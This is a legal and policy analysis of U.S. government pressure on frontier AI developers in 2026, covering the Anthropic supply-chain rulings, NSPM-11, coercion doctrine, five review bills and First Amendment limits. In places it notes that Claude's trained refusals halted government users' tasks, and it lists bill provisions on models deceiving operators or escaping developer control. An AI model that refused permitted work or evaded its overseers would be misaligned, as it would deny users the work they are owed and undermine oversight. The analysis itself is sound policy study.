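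How well this would have worked against Anthropic depends on what officials ordered. They could have asked for the existing Claude Gov model without the two prohibitions. Anthropic would not have needed to build anything, because the prohibitions existed only in the contract. Its best defence would have been a rule in the regulations under the Act that lets a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. The government could have replied that those terms cover things like price and payment, not control over how the armed forces use a product. Both readings of the rule are plausible.

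Officials could also have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks, but that would have been harder to justify. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a model with different behaviour is arguably a different product. Anthropic could also have argued that choosing which values to train into a model is a form of expression, which the government can't dictate.

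The Act is poorly suited to delaying a release. Section 101 is meant to make companies supply things, and the President can use it to control the general distribution of a material only if he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. A model behind an API isn't obviously scarce, although the computing power that runs it may be. An official who wanted to slow a launch could try to claim the computing power for government work, but this would be a strained use of the law and would probably lead to a lawsuit.

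### Two rulings on the supply-chain designation

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | Section 3252, on the military's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
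| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Other measures under review | The President's order to all agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | None |
| Free speech claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael had written after the public announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to a model after the military deployed it, and the government backed away from the claim. The government still argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, and that it could no longer trust the company. Michael had linked this distrust in his memorandum to Anthropic's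 "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She also held that section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to forbid contractors' unrelated business. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a more favourable view of the Pentagon's case. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, describing the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained", according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Pentagon had grounds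 to doubt that Claude would work when needed, because restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

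The words "any person" explain part of the difference, because the 2018 Act didn't require the Pentagon to treat Anthropic as an enemy, but they don't explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Lin's argument about motive is stronger. Both announcements attacked Anthropic's ideology, and Michael probably wouldn't have kept negotiating with a company he thought might sabotage the armed forces. But the appeals court was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and a buyer has an ordinary reason to stop buying when it can't get the terms it wants.

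The reasoning could apply to other developers, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but don't let the government enforce the President's ban across all agencies or Hegseth's wider boycott.

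Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic argues in its 13 October petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

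### Memorandum 11 and federal contract terms

The Pentagon now asks every AI supplier to accept the "any lawful use" term it asked Anthropic to accept. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed his department to put the clause in every contract for AI services. President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) of 5 June extended a similar policy to the other national security agencies.

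The memorandum requires agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes these companies as ones that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Suppliers also need the government's approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

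The rule against unapproved changes is reasonable for a system in the field, because an unexpected update could ruin an operation. But the rule could also delay repairs. A developer that discovers a serious jailbreak can update the public version the same day but would need the government's agreement to update the military's copy.

The White House says agencies should buy the most advanced models from several suppliers, which makes it easier for them to drop any one company. But agencies still need the best models, so a developer whose model is much better than its rivals' has some bargaining power. Breaking Defense pointed out that the memorandum allows a waiver for Claude Mythos, which the NSA was using while the Pentagon was excluding its maker.

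Civilian agencies have their own conditions. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires contracts for language models to include standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke those standards, the supplier has to pay for removing the model.

None of these terms concerns the date of a public release, and a company can avoid them by not selling to the government. But "pattern of conduct" is vague, and a developer with large federal contracts may wonder whether turning down a White House request about a launch would count.

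### The price of saying no

A rough calculation shows which costs matter most. OpenAI waited 13 days between its preview and its general release. Commerce's order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. Suppose a developer fears only an 18-day shutdown, and loses the same amount for each day its new model is off the market. Waiting costs it 13 days of sales. Refusing costs it 18 days of sales multiplied by the probability of an order. It should therefore wait only if that probability is above

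13 ÷ 18 ≈ 72%

Now suppose a clash with the government would also cost it customers and contracts worth another 100 days of sales. The break-even probability falls to

13 ÷ (18 + 100) ≈ 11%

The 100 days are invented, and the real cost of waiting is lower because the preview partners also pay. Still, the example shows that a developer would not wait just to avoid a short shutdown, but would wait to avoid lasting damage, even if it thought that damage unlikely. The Pentagon dispute is therefore relevant to releases, although it was not about one.

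Anthropic's losses were smaller than it had feared. Lin suspended the broadest measures on 26 March, within a month of the announcements. Government lawyers later pointed out that Anthropic was still speaking freely and that its valuation had risen. Lin answered that her injunction was the reason. A company deciding whether to refuse a request can't count on getting an injunction, particularly after the September ruling.

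Both cases also involve the same company, which had unusually bad relations with the administration, so OpenAI might have faced a smaller risk. But Kessler warned the whole industry in July that BIS could restrict models whose developers bypassed the executive order's route. A careful board would have to take the risk seriously, even if it couldn't quantify it.

### The law on informal coercion

The Constitution sets some limits on what officials can achieve by asking. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it recommended obscenity prosecutions to the state's Attorney General. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done, and one distributor stopped selling the listed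 books. The commission had no power to ban anything, and the state argued that it only gave advice. The Supreme Court looked at what had happened in practice and held that the commission had set up an unconstitutional system of censorship, reasoning that people don't lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA's case to go ahead. Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. Under the ruling, officials may criticise a viewpoint and try to persuade companies to abandon those who hold it, but they may not threaten government action to punish or suppress speech.

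To bring such a claim, a plaintiff must describe conduct that a reasonable person could, in context, understand as a threat of adverse government action made to punish or suppress speech. Courts commonly consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. None of these factors decides a case by itself.

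For GPT-5.6, the easiest question to answer is whether the officials had power over the developer. The two White House offices can't punish a developer themselves, but neither could the Rhode Island commission. Lutnick discussed the launch with Altman on 24 June. He could restrict a model by letter and had done so 12 days earlier.

Reports differ on what Lutnick said. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware gave a stronger second-hand account, that he called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. So soon after the Anthropic order, that warning could reasonably sound like a threat even if Lutnick named no penalty. The Axios version could still amount to pressure, but a court could more easily treat it as a request.

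OpenAI's reaction is also ambiguous. Altman told his staff in a memo that officials were approving customers, which suggests he saw the decision as theirs. In public, the company presented the limited preview as voluntary, and Altman called the talks "collaborative". A company that wants to keep good relations with officials would probably say this whether or not it felt threatened, so the public statements deserve less weight than the memo.

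The larger obstacle is proving that officials meant to suppress speech. They said they were worried that a model could help people break into computers, and nobody has shown that they objected to any opinion. Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* quotes John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, who described AI as an "extraordinarily powerful expressive technology" that a few people would soon control. A court could accept that description and still find that the request concerned what the model can do. It is also unsettled whether releasing a model counts as speech, a question that matters even more when the government issues a formal ban. On the public evidence, a plaintiff suing over GPT-5.6 would have some chance of proving a threat but would probably fail to prove that officials intended to suppress speech.

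A legal challenge would also need a plaintiff. OpenAI had little reason to sue the officials it was negotiating with, and the restrictions ended before a court was likely to rule. A customer who wanted the model would have had to show that the government caused the delay, rather than OpenAI's own judgement. The Supreme Court dismissed a similar case on those grounds in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), which concerned officials' pressure on social media companies. Damages are also hard to get. After the NRA's case returned to the lower courts, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages.

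The two Anthropic rulings make it harder to predict how far the law would protect a developer that was punished for refusing a request. Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the government's argument that a dispute over contract terms involves no speech. The D.C. Circuit, however, treated Anthropic's refusal itself as the lawful reason for excluding it. Officials could use that reasoning to say they acted against a company because it refused to delay a launch, regardless of what it had said in public. A developer that openly criticised the request would have better evidence of retaliation, but might also make retaliation more likely. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors will become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If AI developers do the same, outsiders will find it harder to learn when officials have asked for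 a delay.

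## Bills that would make federal review mandatory

At least five proposals since 2024 would put some of the government's voluntary review into law. None had become law by early December 2026, and none would make every frontier model wait for official approval. They differ most in who could stop a release and how much evidence that person or agency would need.

### Five proposals compared

The earliest of the five bills was the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in the U.S. Senate in December 2024. It would have let a new Commerce Department office prohibit a model's release. The bill lapsed two weeks after it was introduced, when that Congress ended.

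In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before they release a model. A much broader draft from Senator Blackburn's office includes a section with the same main headings as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

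Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. In July they introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was the main AI safety bill before Congress in autumn 2026.

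The fifth proposal came from a developer, Anthropic, which had been showing a confidential draft bill to members of Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October.

| | S. 5616 (2024) | Hawley–Blumenthal (2025) | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Anthropic draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, available in the US, and either general-purpose or built for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work | Over 10^26 operations | Those of large frontier developers | Over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers | Frontier models |
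| Who tests | The developer, using a government test | Energy Department | Outside auditors, twice a year | Licensed outside evaluators, who report at least every six months | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |
| Must the developer wait? | Must test and give notice first, but need not wait for the result | Until it is taking part in the programme | No wait reported | No | No wait reported |
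| Who can block, and on what showing | A Commerce under secretary, for insufficiently mitigated weapons or cyber risks | Nobody can block over bad test results | No such power reported | The Commerce Secretary, for a present or impending catastrophic risk | A federal court, if Commerce proves an imminent catastrophic risk |
| For how long | No limit | – | – | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Not reported |
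| Appeal | To the Commerce Secretary | None | Not reported | Hearing in the department, then federal court | A court decides from the start |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly defying a ban | At least $1 million a day | Not reported | Up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order | Not reported |
| State law | No clause | No clause | Three-year bar on laws aimed at model development | Bars state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar bar, plus a bar on state orders suspending a model |

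### The 2024 review office

Under S. 5616, the office would design a test of whether a model makes chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats easier for a person to create than they would be without any covered model. The developer would run the test, submit the results and give written notice that it wanted to release the model. The under secretary could then open a review and would have 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it.

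If the review found that the developer had not done enough to reduce these risks, the under secretary could prohibit the release but would have to explain why. The developer could ask for another 90-day review or ask the Commerce Secretary to reconsider within 90 days. The bill did not provide for a court appeal, though general administrative law would probably have allowed one.

The bill forbids the release of a model that the under secretary "has" prohibited, but not the release of one still under review. A developer could therefore have released a model the day after giving notice, unless Commerce had used a separate power to set timelines by regulation. A later ban could still have shut down an API, but it would have come too late for weights that people had already downloaded.

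The bill also barred the office from requiring tests for any other danger. It was written to address people misusing a model, so the office could not have required a test of whether a model would escape its developer's control.

### Testing without a pass mark

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers far more dangers, including loss of control, deception of operators, and serious harm to civil liberties and labour markets. The Energy Department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not lawfully release the model, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

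The bill sets no test score that a model must reach. The department would give the developer a formal report, but the developer could release the model however bad the report was. The bill is mainly a way to collect evidence for a later law. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to develop options for handling superintelligence, including nationalisation.

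The bill does not define what counts as enough participation. If testing took six months, a developer could argue that it was free to launch because it had handed over everything the testers asked for. The department could reply that participation includes waiting for the tests to finish. Under that reading, the department could delay a launch indefinitely, because the bill sets no deadline for testing and provides no appeal.

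### The FRONTIER Act

The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act required audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft's three-year bar on state laws was more controversial, and House Democrats opposed it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

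The July bill sets three levels of duty. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report at release and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly outside audit. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation.

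These organisations would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Each would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. It could lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had caught the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This would give evaluators a reason to be strict, but the bill would also shield them from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

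The evaluators judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. The bill does not explain how to estimate the benefits or the risk, and evaluators who overestimate the benefits could approve a very dangerous model.

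If the evaluators find the precautions inadequate, the developer has 14 days to tell them how it will respond. For this part of the process, the bill sets penalties for refusing access or failing to report, but not for inadequate precautions. Stopping the model requires a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". An evaluator that finds such a risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

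The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, so the Secretary needs a new finding after at most 135 days. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington. The Secretary must also state in each order how the developer can get it lifted, which Secretary Lutnick did not do in his June letter to Anthropic.

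The summary describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would only partly protect developers against a repeat of June. A future Secretary could argue that Lutnick's stated ground, the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, is different from imminent catastrophic risk. The new procedure would not cover models trained with less than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it to keep up with more efficient training.

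The FRONTIER Act would improve incident reporting considerably. California requires developers to report loss of control only if it causes death or injury, while the Act has no such condition and sets a 72-hour deadline. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in if the models were above the compute threshold. States would lose their own rules on these subjects, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers for violations.

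### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's draft

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on AI policy in June 2026, days before the export control letter. Rozenshtein quotes him arguing that the government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of a model that outside assessment had found "to present unacceptable risks". Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and he had good reason to worry about both because his company was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

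The October draft gives far more weight to the protection than to the power. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. This power is narrower than the one Amodei described, because a risk can be unacceptable long before it is imminent. An Anthropic spokesperson nevertheless said the bill represented proposals the company had advocated since June.

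According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Commerce would have to petition a federal court for an order and make its own detailed case. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

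Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticised the evaluators' role. Evaluators would register with Commerce but certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The ban on result-based fees would not prevent this, because a developer unhappy with a strict evaluator could hire another one next time.

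Critics also objected that the draft would permanently bar Commerce from setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and would keep states from setting those standards themselves. The draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. States are already trying to restrict developers. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Calvin argued that the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

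The requirement to go to court is the most defensible part of the draft. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June and, by its account, only verbal evidence, whereas a judge would have asked for more evidence. Courts can also move fairly quickly. A judge suspended the broadest measures against Anthropic 17 days after it sued over the Pentagon dispute. But 17 days is a long time if the danger is imminent. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order handles imminent danger better, because the Secretary can act first and has to justify the order soon afterwards.

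The draft has some advantages over the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, failures of containment and AI systems that do AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

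### Who wins when the tests are disputed

A licence requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough, while a blocking power requires the government to show that it is dangerous, a difference that matters most when the model's safety is uncertain.

Suppose Calder, the invented developer, wants to release a model that is highly capable in biology. Government testers report that it helped amateurs with a difficult step in making a pathogen. Calder's scientists reply that the amateurs could have found the same help in a textbook. A fair-minded expert who has read both reports puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 30%.

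Suppose that a licensing law requires the developer to show at least a 95% chance that its model is safe, while a blocking law requires the government to show more than a 50% chance that it is dangerous. The evidence shows a 70% chance that Calder's model is safe, so Calder can't get a licence under the first law, but the government can't block the model under the second, because the chance of danger is only 30%. The two laws would give different results for any model with a chance of danger between about 5% and 50%.

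Most of this difference comes from how much each side must prove. If both laws used a more-likely-than-not standard, Calder would win under both, and the burden of proof would matter only in an exact tie. A licensing law with a lenient standard could therefore stop fewer models than a strict blocking law.

Under a licence, Calder's model stays off the market while the experts argue, whereas under a blocking power it is usually already on sale. That may be tolerable for a model behind an API, but if the weights are open, a government that wins the argument a month after release can do little about the copies already downloaded.

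The burden of proof also affects how hard each side looks for evidence. Calder knows more about its model than anyone else. If it needs a licence, it has a reason to test thoroughly, because doubt counts against it, but under a blocking power it has a reason to avoid tests that might produce bad results. The FRONTIER Act partly solves this problem by giving evaluators access to the largest developers' systems and unredacted records.

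The bills are hard to classify as either licences or blocking powers. S. 5616 is formally a blocking power, but the under secretary would only have to decide that Calder had not reduced the risk enough, so Calder would probably lose. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill looks more like a licence because it forbids release until a condition is met, but Calder would win simply by taking part in the tests. Under Anthropic's draft, Calder would almost certainly win, since a 30% chance that a model is dangerous falls well short of proof that a catastrophe is imminent.

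The result under the FRONTIER Act is harder to predict. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. The Secretary could argue that a 30% chance is a material risk and that the risk is present today, even if any attack is years away. Calder would reply that "imminent" has to mean more than that. The Secretary could probably keep the model offline for the first 45 days. After that, the outcome would depend on which reading the courts preferred.

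For models behind an API, a government power to block releases, combined with compulsory testing and short emergency orders, seems better than requiring approval, because a wrong decision to block or allow a release can usually be corrected. The case for requiring approval is much stronger for models with open weights. None of the five proposals distinguishes between the two in its rules for blocking a release.

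### New entrants and large firms

A common objection to licensing is that it protects the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers can pay for lawyers and test teams, they can withstand a few months of delay, and they already know the officials. A start-up with one model has no income while it waits. If large developers also help write the tests, they can make their own methods the standard.

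Compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from smaller developers. If compliance costs $20 million a year, the three-year total of $60 million is 1.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion over that period, but 120% for one that earns $50 million.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act reply that the expensive duties apply only to the largest companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is a good answer for that bill, but it works less well for S. 5616 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would put the same duties on every developer above the compute threshold. S. 5616 states that new requirements should not bar new entrants, but its rules contain no exemption for them. Its supporters could still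 reply that a company able to pay for 10^26 operations is not a small business.

Exempting smaller companies also has a drawback. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company must meet both the revenue and the spending conditions. A laboratory that raised $12 billion and sold nothing would not count even as "large", so it would escape the framework, the audits and the independent evaluators whatever it built. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against its model, but would have less information. A better rule would exempt companies with low spending and ignore revenue, which doesn't affect how dangerous a model is.

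### The White House and Congress

The administration has rejected mandatory licensing, mainly because it thinks regulation would slow American companies down. On 19 September President Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, Lau and colleagues reported. Ten days later he signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies committed to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings.

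The accord covers some of the same ground as the FRONTIER Act, but it is voluntary. Companies can start on it at once, while regulations take months to write. But it does little about a company that stops cooperating, and the administration resorted to an export licence requirement when Anthropic kept Fable 5 online in June. Officials may also prefer the present arrangement because it leaves them more freedom than a statute with deadlines, written findings and hearings. Rozenshtein argued after the June order that Congress should set proper standards and a defined process if the government wants to be able to switch models off.

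Congress has moved slowly. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing in August for a September committee vote on the bill and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Republican senators also blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends.

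## Constitutional and statutory limits on stopping a release

A developer could challenge an order stopping its model's release in court by arguing that the order violates the First Amendment or that Congress never gave officials the power to issue it. Both arguments have some force, but neither is certain to succeed. The Supreme Court has not decided whether releasing an AI model is speech, and Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the usual rules that let people sue an agency.

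### Why courts distrust prior restraint

A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops speech before it happens, instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down "malicious" newspapers. The Court said the guarantee of a free press existed mainly to prevent such restraints.

Courts distrust prior restraints, which are government orders that block speech before publication. A censor can refuse or delay publication without proving a case, as a prosecutor would have to do after publication, and the public can't judge whether words it never read were really dangerous. When the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court refused to block publication. Justice Stewart wrote that the government would have to show that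 publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

Courts tolerate licensing schemes a little more than outright bans on publication. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, such as a ban on publishing classified research, from an "administrative" one, such as requiring a licence to release a model. Courts can accept an administrative restraint if the scheme has clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. These safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them.

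### Encryption software and the hydrogen bomb

The closest precedents date from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department refused permission for both, according to a Lawfare account of the case. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that source code was speech, like mathematical or musical notation.

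Two of three appeals judges agreed in 1999, objecting that the rules let officials refuse a licence almost at will, with no firm deadline and no proper court review. The judges expressly left open whether machine-readable object code is protected, although Mark and Scher read the opinion as denying it protection. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore persuasive but not binding.

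*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it.

The government did better against Philip Karn, an engineer who wanted to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the book's source code. The State Department allowed the book but not the disk. A judge in Washington upheld this decision in 1996, reasoning that officials were worried about what the disk could do, not the ideas on it. An appeals court later sent the case back without deciding the constitutional question.

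The government's best precedent for stopping the release of very dangerous information is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed such injunctions. No higher court ruled on the case, because the government dropped it about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. In 2025 Mark and Scher noted that everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The Hugging Face break-in has since given the government some evidence of harm by AI, but a break-in at one company does far less harm than a hydrogen bomb could.

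### Whether a model is speech

A developer's free speech case against a licence requirement would run like this:

1. Publishing a model, or serving it to users, is speech.
2. A requirement to get a licence first is a prior restraint on that speech.
3. The government can't show a danger serious enough to justify the restraint.

Whether the opening premise is true depends on which part of the model the government restricts.

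The premise is strongest for source code, such as the programs that train a model, because people write it and others read it and learn from it. But code is also the part of a model least likely to be in dispute. A developer with a closed model usually wants to keep its training code secret, and an order against the model doesn't stop anyone from publishing code.

It is much harder to say whether model weights are protected speech. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, since they are billions of numbers that instruct a machine and that engineers never discuss one by one. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines whether weights count as protected expression at all, given that courts distinguish functional from expressive material. A developer could reply that scientists publish weights so that others can study them, but it would need evidence. In February 2026 a federal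 appeals court rejected a challenge by Defense Distributed, which wanted to share designs for 3D-printed guns. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges accepted that code could be protected speech but found that the company hadn't shown that its own code was expressive. Under that test, a university that publishes weights alongside a paper would have a better chance than a company that publishes them for use in products.

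Restricting weights may burden speech even if the weights themselves are not speech. Paper and ink aren't speech either, but in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax that large newspapers paid on them.

AI models' outputs at least look like speech. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the first court to consider whether a language model's output is speech said it was "not prepared" to hold that it is, and that the case, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, settled without a final answer. Lyons thinks the First Amendment protects many outputs. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) says the judge's doubts defied law and logic.

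A court will probably protect most model outputs, because of either the user's intentions or the reader's rights. The main argument against protection is that a model has no intentions, and that noise doesn't become speech just because someone hears it. Mark and Scher make the good point that the user does have intentions. Someone who asks a model to draft a letter is speaking with the help of a tool, even if the draft isn't quite what they had in mind. Readers also have rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, although its authors abroad could hardly claim First Amendment rights themselves.

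A government lawyer would compare closing an API to closing a shop, since API access is a service. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, holding that the First Amendment did not apply. But the prostitution had nothing to do with the books, whereas a model helps a hacker by producing text, the same product that other users pay for. An order that shuts down an API also stops every harmless conversation, so a court would probably treat it as a burden on speech even if access itself is not speech.

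The nationality of the users complicates First Amendment challenges to export orders. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Foreigners living in the United States generally do, and so does an American developer that wants to reach an audience overseas. The June order against Anthropic restricted all three groups.

### The reply that a model is a tool

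The government's main reply is that it regulates what a model does, regardless of the content of its output. If a court agrees, the rule is content-neutral and only has to pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires that it serve an important interest, such as preventing cyberattacks, without restricting much more speech than necessary. A rule that singles out speech by its subject is content-based and faces strict scrutiny, which requires that it be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Content-neutral permit schemes also need fewer of the *Freedman* safeguards, although they still need standards and court review.

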